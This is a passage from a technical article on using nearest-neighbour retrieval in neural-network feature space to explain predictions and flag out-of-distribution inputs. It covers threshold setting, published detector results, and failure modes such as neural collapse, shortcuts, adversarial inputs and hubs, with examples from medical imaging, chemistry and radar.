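| NN-kNN | SVHN | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Provenance network, simplest version | CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 65.1% |

The wrapper box is the most practical choice for a developer who already has a trained network, because it needs no retraining and loses little accuracy. It also satisfies Dodge's condition for a sound explanation, since the neighbours decide the output. A person who disputes a decision can find out which training examples would have to be removed to change the vote. Su and colleagues found such a set for every test input, with a median size of 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs.

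However, these removals don't change the feature vectors, so they don't undo what the network learned from the removed examples. A wrapper box also doesn't show why the network placed a new scan near the nine that voted for "haemorrhage"; it only lists them. If all nine have the same hospital's stamp, that list is accurate even if the scans have nothing else in common.

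## Using distance to judge whether an input suits the model

The search returns neighbours from the training set for any query, but their labels are useful evidence only if the network learned to handle that kind of input. It may not have if the query is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or population than the training data.

A person can notice a mismatch between the query and the retrieved examples. A doctor reading a child's head scan, for example, might see that the nearest training scans all come from adults. Some mismatches, such as a different make of scanner, may not be visible, so the display should also give the patient's age group and the scanner model if the store holds them.

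A program can also measure the distance from an input to its neighbours and flag the input if that distance is unusually large. The program can check every input, but it reduces all differences to one number, from which a person can't tell whether a difference matters medically.

Chemists who predict the properties of new compounds use the term "applicability domain" for the range of inputs on which they expect a model to be reliable. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that this range has no single true definition, and they tried four. Each used a different criterion for whether a material was inside the domain: chemical similarity to the training data, a small model error on that material, a small typical error on a group of such materials, or accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty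 for the group.

Distance measures similarity, but users mostly want to know about errors. Schultz and colleagues generally found larger errors and worse uncertainty estimates for materials with few similar training examples. A warning based on distance is useful only if errors tend to increase with distance, so developers have to check that this holds for their own data.

### A breast-tissue classifier

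Amato, Calderaro and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Learning in Histopathological Image Classification*, built a system that classifies microscope images of breast tissue as benign or malignant. Their dataset held 7,909 images from 82 patients. An existing image network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and a new layer reduced these to 512. They trained the new layer on groups of three images: an image a, an image p of the same class and an image n of the other class. The loss was

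max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

which is zero once n is further from a than p is by at least the margin m. Images of the same class therefore end up close together. The nearest training images then vote on the diagnosis, and the system can show them with their distances.

Amato and colleagues tested unsuitable inputs by submitting images of bowel polyps and of other tissue from a different collection. The vote still gave each image a class, because it always assigns one. But on a two-dimensional map of the feature vectors, these images lay far from all the breast images. The researchers conclude that an examiner who saw this could dismiss the classification as meaningless.

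The map is the only evidence for this, since they did not set a distance threshold or count how many bowel images it would have flagged. The mapping method, UMAP, can also distort distances between groups, so the gap may be wider on the map than it is between the original vectors.

The maps also show errors that a distance alarm would probably miss, because the system can misclassify an input that is well inside the applicability domain. Misclassified breast images generally lay inside the cluster for the wrong class, close to many training images. The system misclassified most of one patient's images, which were spread over both clusters.

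### Setting a threshold

Sun and colleagues used neighbour distance to automatically flag inputs that may not suit the model. Their method needs only a trained network and inputs from the same source as the training data.

1. Divide each training example's feature vector by its length, so that every stored vector has length 1. This is called normalising.
2. Normalise the query's feature vector in the same way.
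3. Find r_k(x), the distance from the query x to its k-th nearest training example.
4. Flag the query if r_k(x) is above a threshold, chosen so that 95% of familiar inputs fall at or below it.

Suppose a hospital sorts 20 held-out scans by the distance to their third-nearest training scan. The 19th distance is 0.42 and the 20th is 0.58, so 19 of the 20 scans (95%) pass a threshold of 0.42. Repeating this with the distance to the nearest training scan gives a threshold of 0.30. The table shows the results for three new scans, with invented distances.

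| New scan | Nearest | Second | Third | Result with k = 1 | Result with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | passes | passes |
| F | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | passes | flagged |
| G | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | flagged | flagged |

F resembles one training scan and no others. That scan may itself be an outlier, such as a blurred image included by mistake. Schultz and colleagues criticise simple distance measures for treating a point near one outlier much like a point near many training examples. Using a larger k reduces this problem.

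Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,280 training images per class. The distance used to flag an input therefore usually differs from the distance to the displayed example, so the display should label the two separately.

Normalising matters because familiar inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than out-of-distribution ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 20° are 3.5 apart, while two of length 2 at an angle of 60° are 2 apart. After normalising, the distances are 0.35 and 1, so the pair with the more similar directions is closer. On an ImageNet network, normalising reduced the share of out-of-distribution images that passed by 61 percentage points. That network was trained in a special way, described below, so the benefit may be smaller for other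 networks.

The unnormalised distance recommended earlier for explanations is still better for limiting how far the logits can differ. A system can use the unnormalised distance to choose the displayed example and the normalised distance to trigger the alarm.

### Misses and false alarms

A false alarm is a familiar input that the program flags, and a miss is an out-of-distribution input that it lets through. The threshold keeps false alarms at about 5% of familiar inputs, so researchers compare methods by their misses.

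Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with images from five other collections. They compared their method with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how widely the features spread in each direction. This measure assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, but a statistical test showed that they did not. The table gives the percentage of images from the other collections that were wrongly accepted. The last column is for a network given contrastive training, which pulls the feature vectors of each class together and pushes different classes apart.

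| Source of the images | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour | k-th neighbour, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.24% | 27.97% | 2.42% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.73% | 18.50% | 1.78% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.02% | 24.68% | 20.06% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% | 8.09% |
| Places | 83.50% | 47.84% | 23.02% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% | 11.07% |

Mahalanobis distance missed fewer images from three of the five collections, but the neighbour distance has the better average because it avoids Mahalanobis distance's very high miss rates on the other two. This is an advantage when nobody knows what kind of unsuitable input will arrive.

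Changing the training helped more than changing the distance. On the contrastively trained network, a method based on Mahalanobis distance missed 16.52%, also much less than either distance missed on the ordinary network. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 100.

A large proportion of alarms can be false even when the miss rate is fairly low. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans a day, 10 of them out-of-distribution, and the detector misses 29% of those 10. It will flag about 7 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 ordinary scans. Only about one alarm in eight will be genuine, and staff may soon start to ignore the alarms.

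Results were worse on ImageNet, where 54.68% of the out-of-distribution images passed with ordinary training and 38.47% passed with contrastive training. The average for ordinary training again covers a wide range, from 10.9% of texture images to 78.2% of photographs of places. A hospital can't assume that a published average applies to the unsuitable scans it will receive.

### Detectors in 2026

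Newer detectors do well on some of the older test collections but still miss most of the hardest images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared 21 detectors, including the k-th neighbour distance. They used a strong ImageNet classifier and picked the best detector for each of 11 older collections. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted between 1.2% of out-of-distribution images, for a collection of plants, and 48.2%, for the hardest collection.

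They then built a harder test from 655 ImageNet validation images that are labelled with one of the 1,000 classes but belong to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Eight classifiers, each paired with its best detector, let through between 64.4% and 80.2% of these images.

The older collections come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may partly be responding to differences in how people took or selected the photographs. The new images don't have this weakness, but they are unusually difficult because people had mistaken them for members of an ImageNet class. The 64.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of misses in everyday use. It is more relevant to a rare disease that looks like a common one, where a hospital would also badly want an alarm.

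Versions of Mahalanobis distance that normalise the feature vectors first were the best detectors for six of the eight classifiers, though by small margins. The plain neighbour distance was not the best for any of the eight. A developer who already has a neighbour search can reasonably start with its distances, but a normalised Mahalanobis distance is also worth trying.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested a model that matches images with text, giving it a list of names for things outside the 1,000 classes. When a language model generated the names, 51.3% of the images passed as members of those classes, compared with only 6.0% when the list contained the correct names. The model could distinguish most of these objects once it had the right names, but nobody can list every unfamiliar object in advance.

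Detectors did much worse on networks that predict a number instead of a class. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on the last hidden layers of networks that predict properties of materials. They split the materials by a feature, such as containing a nitride or having a cubic crystal, then trained on the larger group and treated the smaller one as out-of-distribution. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random out-of-distribution material as less familiar than a random in-distribution one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 264 tests, the distance to the 20th neighbour averaged 0.512, and the best detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training example, averaged 0.531.

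To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using the feature vectors and the correct answers. For networks predicting refractive index or shear modulus, the classifier averaged 0.60, so the vectors held some information that the detectors had missed. For the other three properties, it averaged about 0.50, even when the materials' compositions differed substantially. A network can probably predict a material's resistance to compression from its density and bond stiffness alone. If it discards the other details, the distance between feature vectors can't reveal differences in them.

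Some of these missed detections may have been harmless, because in 111 of the 264 tests the network's error was no larger on the out-of-distribution group than on the familiar one. In the other 153, cosine similarity detected the out-of-distribution group better when the error increased more. Its score rose by about 0.18 for each doubling of the error, but this relationship explained less than half of the variation between tests.

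### Distance and the size of the error

The clearest evidence that distance can predict error comes from chemistry. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 1,901 examples to predict an energy difference in metal compounds. Its average error was 8.6 kcal/mol on 116 compounds chosen to be unlike the training data, compared with 1.5 on the training data itself.

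They then accepted predictions only for compounds whose last-hidden-layer vectors were close to those of training compounds. For the closest quarter or so, about 30 compounds, the average error fell to 3 kcal/mol. They could accept 76 compounds while keeping the average error below 6 kcal/mol, compared with 64 when they measured distance between the inputs. No cut-off on input distance brought the average error below 5 kcal/mol.

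A distance is not in units of energy, so Janet and colleagues converted it into an expected error. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution whose variance has a fixed part and a part that grows with distance, and they estimated both parts from about 20 of the test compounds. If this model is right, about 68% of errors should be smaller than one standard deviation. In fact 77% were, so the estimated errors were slightly too large. A common alternative is to train ten networks and use the spread of their predictions as the expected error, but only 44% of errors were smaller than one standard deviation when it was estimated this way.

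This comparison favours distance, because the researchers fitted its scale to some of the test compounds but left the spread of the ten networks' predictions unadjusted. Before any cut-off, the two estimates correlated about equally well with the size of the errors. Much of distance's advantage may therefore come from the fitting, which a developer could also apply to the spread. Distance still has the benefit of needing one network instead of ten.

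Distance also helped identify which compounds to study next. When the researchers added the ten most distant compounds to the training data and retrained the network, the average error fell from 8.6 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Leaving those ten out of the test without retraining would have reduced the error to 7.7, so more than half of the improvement came from no longer counting the hardest cases.

These results are compatible with the near-random scores in *MOOD* because Janet and colleagues deliberately chose compounds on which the network was likely to do badly. Its average error on them was almost six times that on the training data. Yu and colleagues also found that distance works best when the error rises sharply.

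Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, tested neighbour distance on a much wider range of chemical data. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared compounds by their chemical fragments, so their results concern neighbour distance in general rather than distance measured in a network's last hidden layer.

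For each new compound, they calculated d, its average distance to the three nearest training compounds. They compared this with the same average for the training compounds, which has mean m and standard deviation s:

z = (d − m)/s.

A compound counted as outside the applicability domain if z was above about 1.64. In a standard normal distribution, 5% of values are above this cutoff.

Predictions were usually worse outside the domain, but the evidence was uneven. Across 12 datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, predictions were worse outside the domain for 67% to 83% of datasets, depending on the measure and the test set. The difference was statistically significant for only 17% to 50%. On 12 toxicity datasets, no difference was significant, probably because the rule put only 4 to 20 compounds outside the domain. But on the pesticide company Syngenta's data on how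 compounds divide between oil and water, every measure was worse outside the domain at all four time points.

The share of compounds outside the domain also varied widely, from 2–4% for the toxicity data to 57–96% for the newer ChEMBL compounds. A check that flags most new inputs does little to help choose which ones to review, but it does show that the training data no longer cover what people are testing.

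Hosni and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's own uncertainty estimates are less reliable outside the domain. In the tests that predicted a number, the model gave a range meant to contain the true value 68% of the time. The ranges usually contained it less often outside the domain than inside. High reported confidence is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a distance alarm.

### A counterexample from radar

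Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that a distance alarm can rank whole sources of data in the wrong order. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images, adding heavy random noise during training. They applied Sun's method with k = 1 and a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The table gives the range over four networks, chosen to span the accuracies that 50 training runs produced on real images.

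| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real, from a higher angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |
| Photographs of objects | 100% | no shared classes |
| Pure noise | 100% | no shared classes |

The alarm flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise, as an operator would want. But it flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, even though every network classified the clean images more accurately. Someone who used the share of flagged images to decide where to trust the networks would have wrongly favored the real images.

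Of the 1,345 clean images in the test, 806 were the originals to which the researchers had added noise for training. The distance flagged 1,238 of the clean images for one network, so at least 699 of those must have been clean versions of its own training images. This partly explains the high accuracy, and it shows how sensitive the distance can be to a change that does little harm. A clean image can have a feature vector unlike that of any noisy image and still be well on the correct side of the decision boundary.

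Rainey and colleagues conclude that the alarm is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy. But their results support a narrower use, because every network did worse on the real images that the alarm flagged than on those it did not.

| Network | Real images flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.2% | 52.2% | 76.3% |
| B | 30.3% | 68.6% | 84.7% |
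| C | 15.8% | 72.3% | 82.8% |
| D | 32.1% | 77.8% | 91.7% |

A person who reviewed only the flagged images would have seen about 47% of the mistakes made by networks A and B, 23% of those made by C and 56% of those made by D. Reviewing the same number of random images would have found between 16% and 32%. Reviewing flagged images is therefore better than reviewing random ones, but three of the four networks made most of their mistakes on images the alarm did not flag.

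The share of flagged images was also a poor way to choose a network. Across all 50 networks, those with fewer flagged real images tended to be somewhat more accurate on them, with a correlation of 0.36. The other three sets of radar images showed no significant relationship. On the images from a higher angle, network D had the most flagged images and the highest accuracy of the four networks, though that set held only 114 images.

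### What to do with a distance alarm

The best-supported use of distance is to stop inputs that are plainly wrong for the model, such as a photograph submitted to a radar classifier. In less obvious cases, a large distance can help decide which predictions a person checks first. The reviewer should see the nearest training examples as well as the distance, since they may show whether the query differs in a way that matters. If the query is a clean copy of a noisy training image, the difference is probably harmless, but if it shows a bowel polyp and the nearest examples show breast tissue, the reviewer should discard the prediction.

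Operators can also track how many inputs the alarm flags each week. If the threshold normally flags 5% of scans and the rate rises to 20%, something has probably changed, such as the scanner, the patients or the software that prepares the images. As the radar results show, this doesn't always mean that accuracy has fallen. To check, operators can have experts label a random sample of recent scans, both flagged and unflagged, and compare the network's accuracy on each group. The most distant scans are also worth labelling and adding to the training set.

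A large distance is much stronger evidence that an input does not suit the model than a small distance is that it does. Some unfamiliar inputs lie close to the training data, and the model can also get ordinary inputs wrong when their distances are normal. DkNN's credibility score, which also uses the neighbours' labels, may catch some of these cases.

The display should reflect these limits. It can show how the scan's distance ranks among those of held-out scans, but it should not call the prediction "unreliable", because a distance cannot establish that. A scan that passes should not get a green tick, because a busy doctor could easily take it to mean that the diagnosis is right.

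## Recognising retrievals that mislead

A nearest neighbour can be close to the query and have the predicted label, yet still mislead the reader about what the network responded to. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) warns that explaining predictions with similar inputs can mislead people when the distance measure does not match human intuition. Such mismatches have several known causes, and developers can test for most of them before anyone relies on the system.

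### Within-class collapse

Developers often keep training a classifier after it gets every training example right, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how feature vectors change in this phase by training 480 image classifiers across three designs and seven datasets. As training went on, the feature vectors of each class moved closer to their average, the class mean, while the means of different classes stayed well apart.

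Within-class collapse is a fall in the ratio of two kinds of variation. The within-class covariance, Σ_W, describes how the feature vectors spread around their own class mean. The between-class covariance, Σ_B, describes how the class means spread around the overall mean. With C classes, the ratio is

trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which plays the part of division for matrices, and the trace adds up the diagonal entries. Complete collapse would bring the ratio to zero.

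With one feature and two classes, the ratio can be calculated from ordinary variances. Suppose the class means are 0 and 10. Each lies 5 from the overall mean, so the between-class variance is 25. If the examples have a standard deviation of 3 around their class means, the ratio is 9/25/2 = 0.18. If further training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.01/25/2 = 0.0002.

When training examples of the same class lie very close together, the choice of nearest neighbour among them is nearly arbitrary. Suppose every training scan labelled "haemorrhage" lies within a distance r of the class mean, and the query lies at a distance D from that mean. The query's distance to each scan is then between D − r and D + r. If D is 1 and r is 0.01, every distance is between 0.99 and 1.01, so the other haemorrhage scans are at most about 2% further away than the nearest one. The network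 also gives all these scans almost the same logits. The retrieved scan is a fair sign of the predicted class, but the shape and position of its bleeding may have nothing to do with the new case.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, reply that the small variation left within each class after collapse still contains useful detail. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until its features had collapsed. They then compressed the feature vectors to two dimensions and used an algorithm to split each merged class into two clusters. The clusters largely matched the original labels, which the algorithm had not seen. A linear classifier trained on these recovered labels identified the original class of more than 93% of the test images, about the same accuracy as a ResNet-18 normally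 reaches when trained on all ten labels. The original classes were still visibly separate after 1,000 passes through the data.

This is good evidence that collapse does not erase everything, but the test was fairly easy. Four of the five pairs combined an animal with a vehicle, and a network may keep the difference between animals and vehicles while losing the difference between two breeds of dog. In the same-subclass test described earlier, where the pairings were random, searching the last hidden layer found the right kind of object no more often than searching the raw inputs.

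Yang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two new classes. At first the feature vectors formed ten clusters, one for each kind of object. Late in training they formed 20, separating cats whose arbitrary labels differed. Two training examples can therefore lie far apart because their labels differ, even if no visible difference explains the distance.

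Collapse is also not universal. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that practical networks usually reduce variation within classes without reaching the exact collapse of idealised models. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions that favour collapse, including error-free labels and training long after the network stops making mistakes on its training data. A medical network with disputed labels, or one whose training was stopped early, may keep more detail within each class.

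Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found no significant fall in within-class variation when they trained networks on CIFAR-100. But Papyan and colleagues reported collapse on datasets including CIFAR-100, so the images alone can't explain the exception. The two teams used different loss functions, and Parker and colleagues used a 50 times weaker penalty on large weights. Either difference might have affected the results, so developers should measure within-class variation in their own network instead of relying on results for a similar dataset.

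They can calculate the ratio from the stored vectors, but they can't tell from it how small is too small for retrieval. A more direct check is to compare, for each held-out query, the distance to the nearest training example with the distance to the hundredth nearest of the same class. If the two distances typically differ by only a percent or two, the display should present the neighbour as one of many similar cases. If the store holds finer labels that the network never saw, such as the type of haemorrhage, developers can also check whether neighbours share them more often than random examples of the same class do.

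Moving the search back a layer or two may not help much, because in most of the networks that Parker and colleagues tested, within-class variation fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off. A second example is more likely to add detail if it comes from a layer before the variation levels off.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A network that only has to tell bananas from tomatoes could do so by colour alone. If it does, a yellow taxi may get almost the same feature vector as a banana, and the search will return a banana at a small distance. Researchers call this feature collapse, because an input that belongs to no class ends up beside the examples of one. Within-class collapse is a different effect, which concerns training examples that share a label.

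*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a small demonstration in which a network learned to separate two groups of points on a plane. The network mapped the plane onto a line, because position along that line was enough to separate the groups. It mapped a point far from both groups onto one of them, so no distance measure applied to the resulting vectors could recover the gap.

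They found the same problem with photographs. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and replaced the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. They tested how often this model ranked a random photograph of a house number as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image; guessing would score 0.5. Some networks had a constraint, explained below, that keeps different inputs apart.

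| Method | Score without constraint | Score with constraint | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL could not distinguish house numbers from familiar photographs at all, although it classified the photographs well. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a toy example in which networks with equal test accuracy differ in whether their features have collapsed. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that small distances can be trusted.

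The table probably overstates the constraint's effect, because the constrained and unconstrained networks also differed in design. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also show that training with a Gaussian process directly encourages collapse, so collapse may be milder in an ordinary classifier.

The constraint requires the distance between two feature vectors to stay in proportion to the distance between the inputs:

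L₁ × d(x, y) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, y),

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, since inputs that differ must have different feature vectors. The upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

A common way to meet the lower limit uses residual connections like those in ResNet, where each block computes f(x) = x + g(x). If g can change by at most L times as much as its input, and L is below 1, then

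‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − L) × ‖x − y‖.

With L = 0.6, each block preserves at least 40% of the distance. After ten such blocks, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, of the original distance. The real loss is usually smaller, but the guarantee alone provides little assurance in a deep network.

Practical networks also depart from the theory. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that developers usually get better results with L above 1, where the guarantee no longer holds. Image networks shrink their grids of activations in later layers, which discards fine detail. The paper shows that, under fairly mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of the images. Differences in fine texture, some of which are medically important, could still be lost.

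Researchers disagree about how best to prevent collapse. In the experiments of *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), most of the benefit came from the residual connections, and also training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a tight upper limit can even worsen the problem by crowding the feature vectors around their average. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) says that choosing the input distance d is difficult for images. If d compares pixels, the constraint preserves the differences in position and colour that a search among feature vectors was supposed to ignore.

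All these remedies require training a new network. For an existing one, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends testing for collapse with chosen features. Developers collect scans with differences that ought to matter, such as a child's skull or a metal implant, and compare these scans' distances to their nearest neighbours with those of ordinary held-out scans. If the distances are about the same, a small distance can't show that the network suits a child's scan.

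The typical sign of this fault is that the two images look clearly different although the distance between them is ordinary. A distance threshold cannot catch it, and the reader can catch it only if the display shows the whole scan. Cropping both images to the suspicious region may remove the evidence that the query is unlike the training data.

### Shared shortcuts

Sometimes the retrieved example really is similar to the input, but in a way that shouldn't affect the prediction. If most of the training scans with bleeding came from one hospital, the network may have learned to recognise that hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The search then retrieves a tagged scan with the right label. A doctor comparing the two scans will probably find some resemblance between the brains and overlook the tag. Some shortcuts are even harder to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting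 Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner.

One study used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs to test whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified in advance. The researchers planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag or stripes to the training images of a single class, or by blurring their background.

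To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They treated a network as dependent on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test nearest neighbours, but one of the explanations they tested ranked the training examples by influence functions, so their results apply to this method only indirectly. When the query carried the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training examples also carried it if the network relied on it. When the query lacked the signal, the test could not distinguish the rankings of networks that relied on it from those of normal networks. The test compared how many top-ranked examples belonged to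 the query's true class, and they warn that this measure can give "illusory confidence" in a faulty network.

The same warning applies to label agreement, which could be almost perfect for a network that recognises haemorrhage by a hospital tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. Those who saw training examples ranked by influence gave both the normal and the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned. Without any explanation, the unwarned participants gave both classifiers a 4. The examples seem to have made people a little more cautious about both classifiers, but did not help them tell the two apart.

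Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as the presence of a tag. It works better here partly because the user has to name the suspected shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. There is also some reason to expect nearest neighbours to do better than influence functions. In Tailor and colleagues' planted-pattern experiment, a search by cosine similarity retrieved nearly the whole responsible group, while influence functions found little of it. But every query in that test carried the pattern. For a query without it, cosine similarity would not have favoured images with the pattern. The experiment also didn't test whether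 people notice a pattern they aren't looking for.

A program can look for shortcuts more systematically than a reader can. The developer stores the hospital, scanner and date with each example, then counts how often neighbours share each of these with the query. Suppose 20% of the stored haemorrhage scans come from hospital A. If 90% of the neighbours retrieved for hospital A's haemorrhage scans also come from hospital A, the network probably represents something specific to that hospital. This could be a tag or a real difference between its patients and those elsewhere.

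To find out whether the tag affects predictions, the developer can repeat the switching test by pasting the tag onto scans that the network classifies as "no haemorrhage". If many predictions change, the network relies on the tag. The developer can also run the reverse test by removing the tag from tagged scans. For a shortcut that is hard to edit, such as the scanner type, the developer can compare the network's accuracy on scans where the shortcut predicts the correct label with its accuracy on scans where the shortcut predicts the wrong one.

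Ross suggests a remedy in which experts mark pairs of examples that should be similar or dissimilar, and a penalty during training pushes the feature vectors to agree with them. This remedy, which Ross did not test, could bring the network's distances closer to a doctor's judgement, but only for differences that the experts thought to mark.

### Altered inputs

Someone can also create a misleading neighbour on purpose. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that, like the one on DkNN, alters an image so that its activations resemble those of a target image from another class. The attacker chooses which hidden layer to match, and the altered image still looks like the original to a person. When the researchers converted the altered images' activations back into images, the results looked like the targets.

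If an attacker alters an input so that its representation at the last hidden layer closely matches that of a target image, every part of the explanation can appear sound. The nearest neighbour may be the target image itself or one much like it. The neighbour's label matches the wrong prediction, and the distance can be small enough to pass any threshold.

The visible sign of an adversarial query is a close neighbour that looks nothing like it. Unlike in feature collapse, the query may look like an ordinary member of another class in the training data, which helps to tell the two apart. As with other adversarial examples, neighbours retrieved from earlier layers may reveal the mismatch, unless the attacker has allowed for that check.

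Another check is to process the same query with a second network, trained from a different random start, and see whether the two networks agree. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of such networks after altering 10% of the test images. Each pair represented the altered images less similarly than the unaltered ones, for several kinds of alteration, including adversarial changes designed against one of the networks. Agreement does not prove safety, because an alteration that fools one network may also fool the other.

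### Hubs

A hub is a training example that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. A reader who sees a hub may think it closely matches their case, not knowing that the system shows it to a large share of its users.

Hubs arise most easily when the vectors have many independent directions of variation. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the mechanism with vectors whose numbers come independently from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. In high dimensions, two such vectors are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem

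‖q − t‖² ≈ ‖q‖² + ‖t‖².

The query's length is the same in every comparison, so the shortest training vectors, which lie closest to the centre, tend to be nearest to many different queries. With 1,000 numbers per vector, a typical squared length is 1,000. A training vector with a squared length of 900 would be about √1,900 = 43.6 from a typical query, compared with 44.7 for an average training vector, and this small difference is enough to make it the nearest example for many queries.

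Real feature vectors do not follow this distribution, but Salvy and colleagues found hubs in all 17 combinations of dataset and feature extractor that they measured. The table shows their results for ImageNet, with five nearest neighbours retrieved for each image. Without hubs, the most frequently retrieved 1% of images would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear.

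| Network producing the features | How often the top 1% appeared, relative to average | Never appeared |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 12.6 times | 20% |
| Inception-v3 | 5.7 times | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 times | 20% |

With VGG16, 1% of the images filled 12.6% of all the places in the lists of neighbours. The worst case was a collection of bedroom photographs, where 1% of the images filled 31% of the places with the same network. These were general-purpose networks, so a classifier's own last hidden layer may have more or fewer hubs (images that appear in unusually many lists).

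A developer who browses the retrieved examples for wrong labels or strange images may never see the ones that are antihubs. Removing the most central examples does not eliminate hubs, because the next most central ones take their place.

Switching to cosine similarity, which scales every vector to the same length, does not solve the problem either. It reduced the figure for the top 1% from 8.8 times to 6.0 and the share of antihubs from 20% to 12%, averaged over the datasets and networks tested. Equal lengths remove hubs completely only if the vectors are spread evenly in every direction. In practice some directions are more crowded, and examples there are retrieved for more queries.

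A better correction takes account of how crowded each training example's surroundings are. For each training example t, the developer computes μ(t), its average distance to its own nearest neighbours. The search then ranks examples by

d(q, t) / √μ(t).

Suppose hub H is 1.0 from the query and has a μ of 0.25, while scan J is 1.2 away and has a μ of 0.81. Their corrected distances are 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 and 1.2/0.9 = 1.33, so J replaces H as the nearest example. Applying this kind of correction once to all the distances in a dataset reduced the average figure for the top 1% to 3.1 times. Repeating it until every example had the same average neighbour distance reduced the figure to 1.7 and left almost no antihubs.

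Computing μ exactly for 50,000 training images requires up to 2.5 billion distance calculations, but they only need to be done once. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes open-source software that measures hubs and applies several corrections, including faster approximate ones.

However, the correction changes what the example means. H is the nearest training example in the network's representation, and the limit on how far the logits can differ is tighter for H than for J. It is usually better to keep the plain nearest neighbour and show how often it is retrieved. The developer can run several thousand held-out queries and store how often the search returns each training example. The caption can then give the share of all scans for which the example is the nearest neighbour, say 3%. If the share is high, the display can add J as a more specific match.

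### Neighbours that change when the network is retrained

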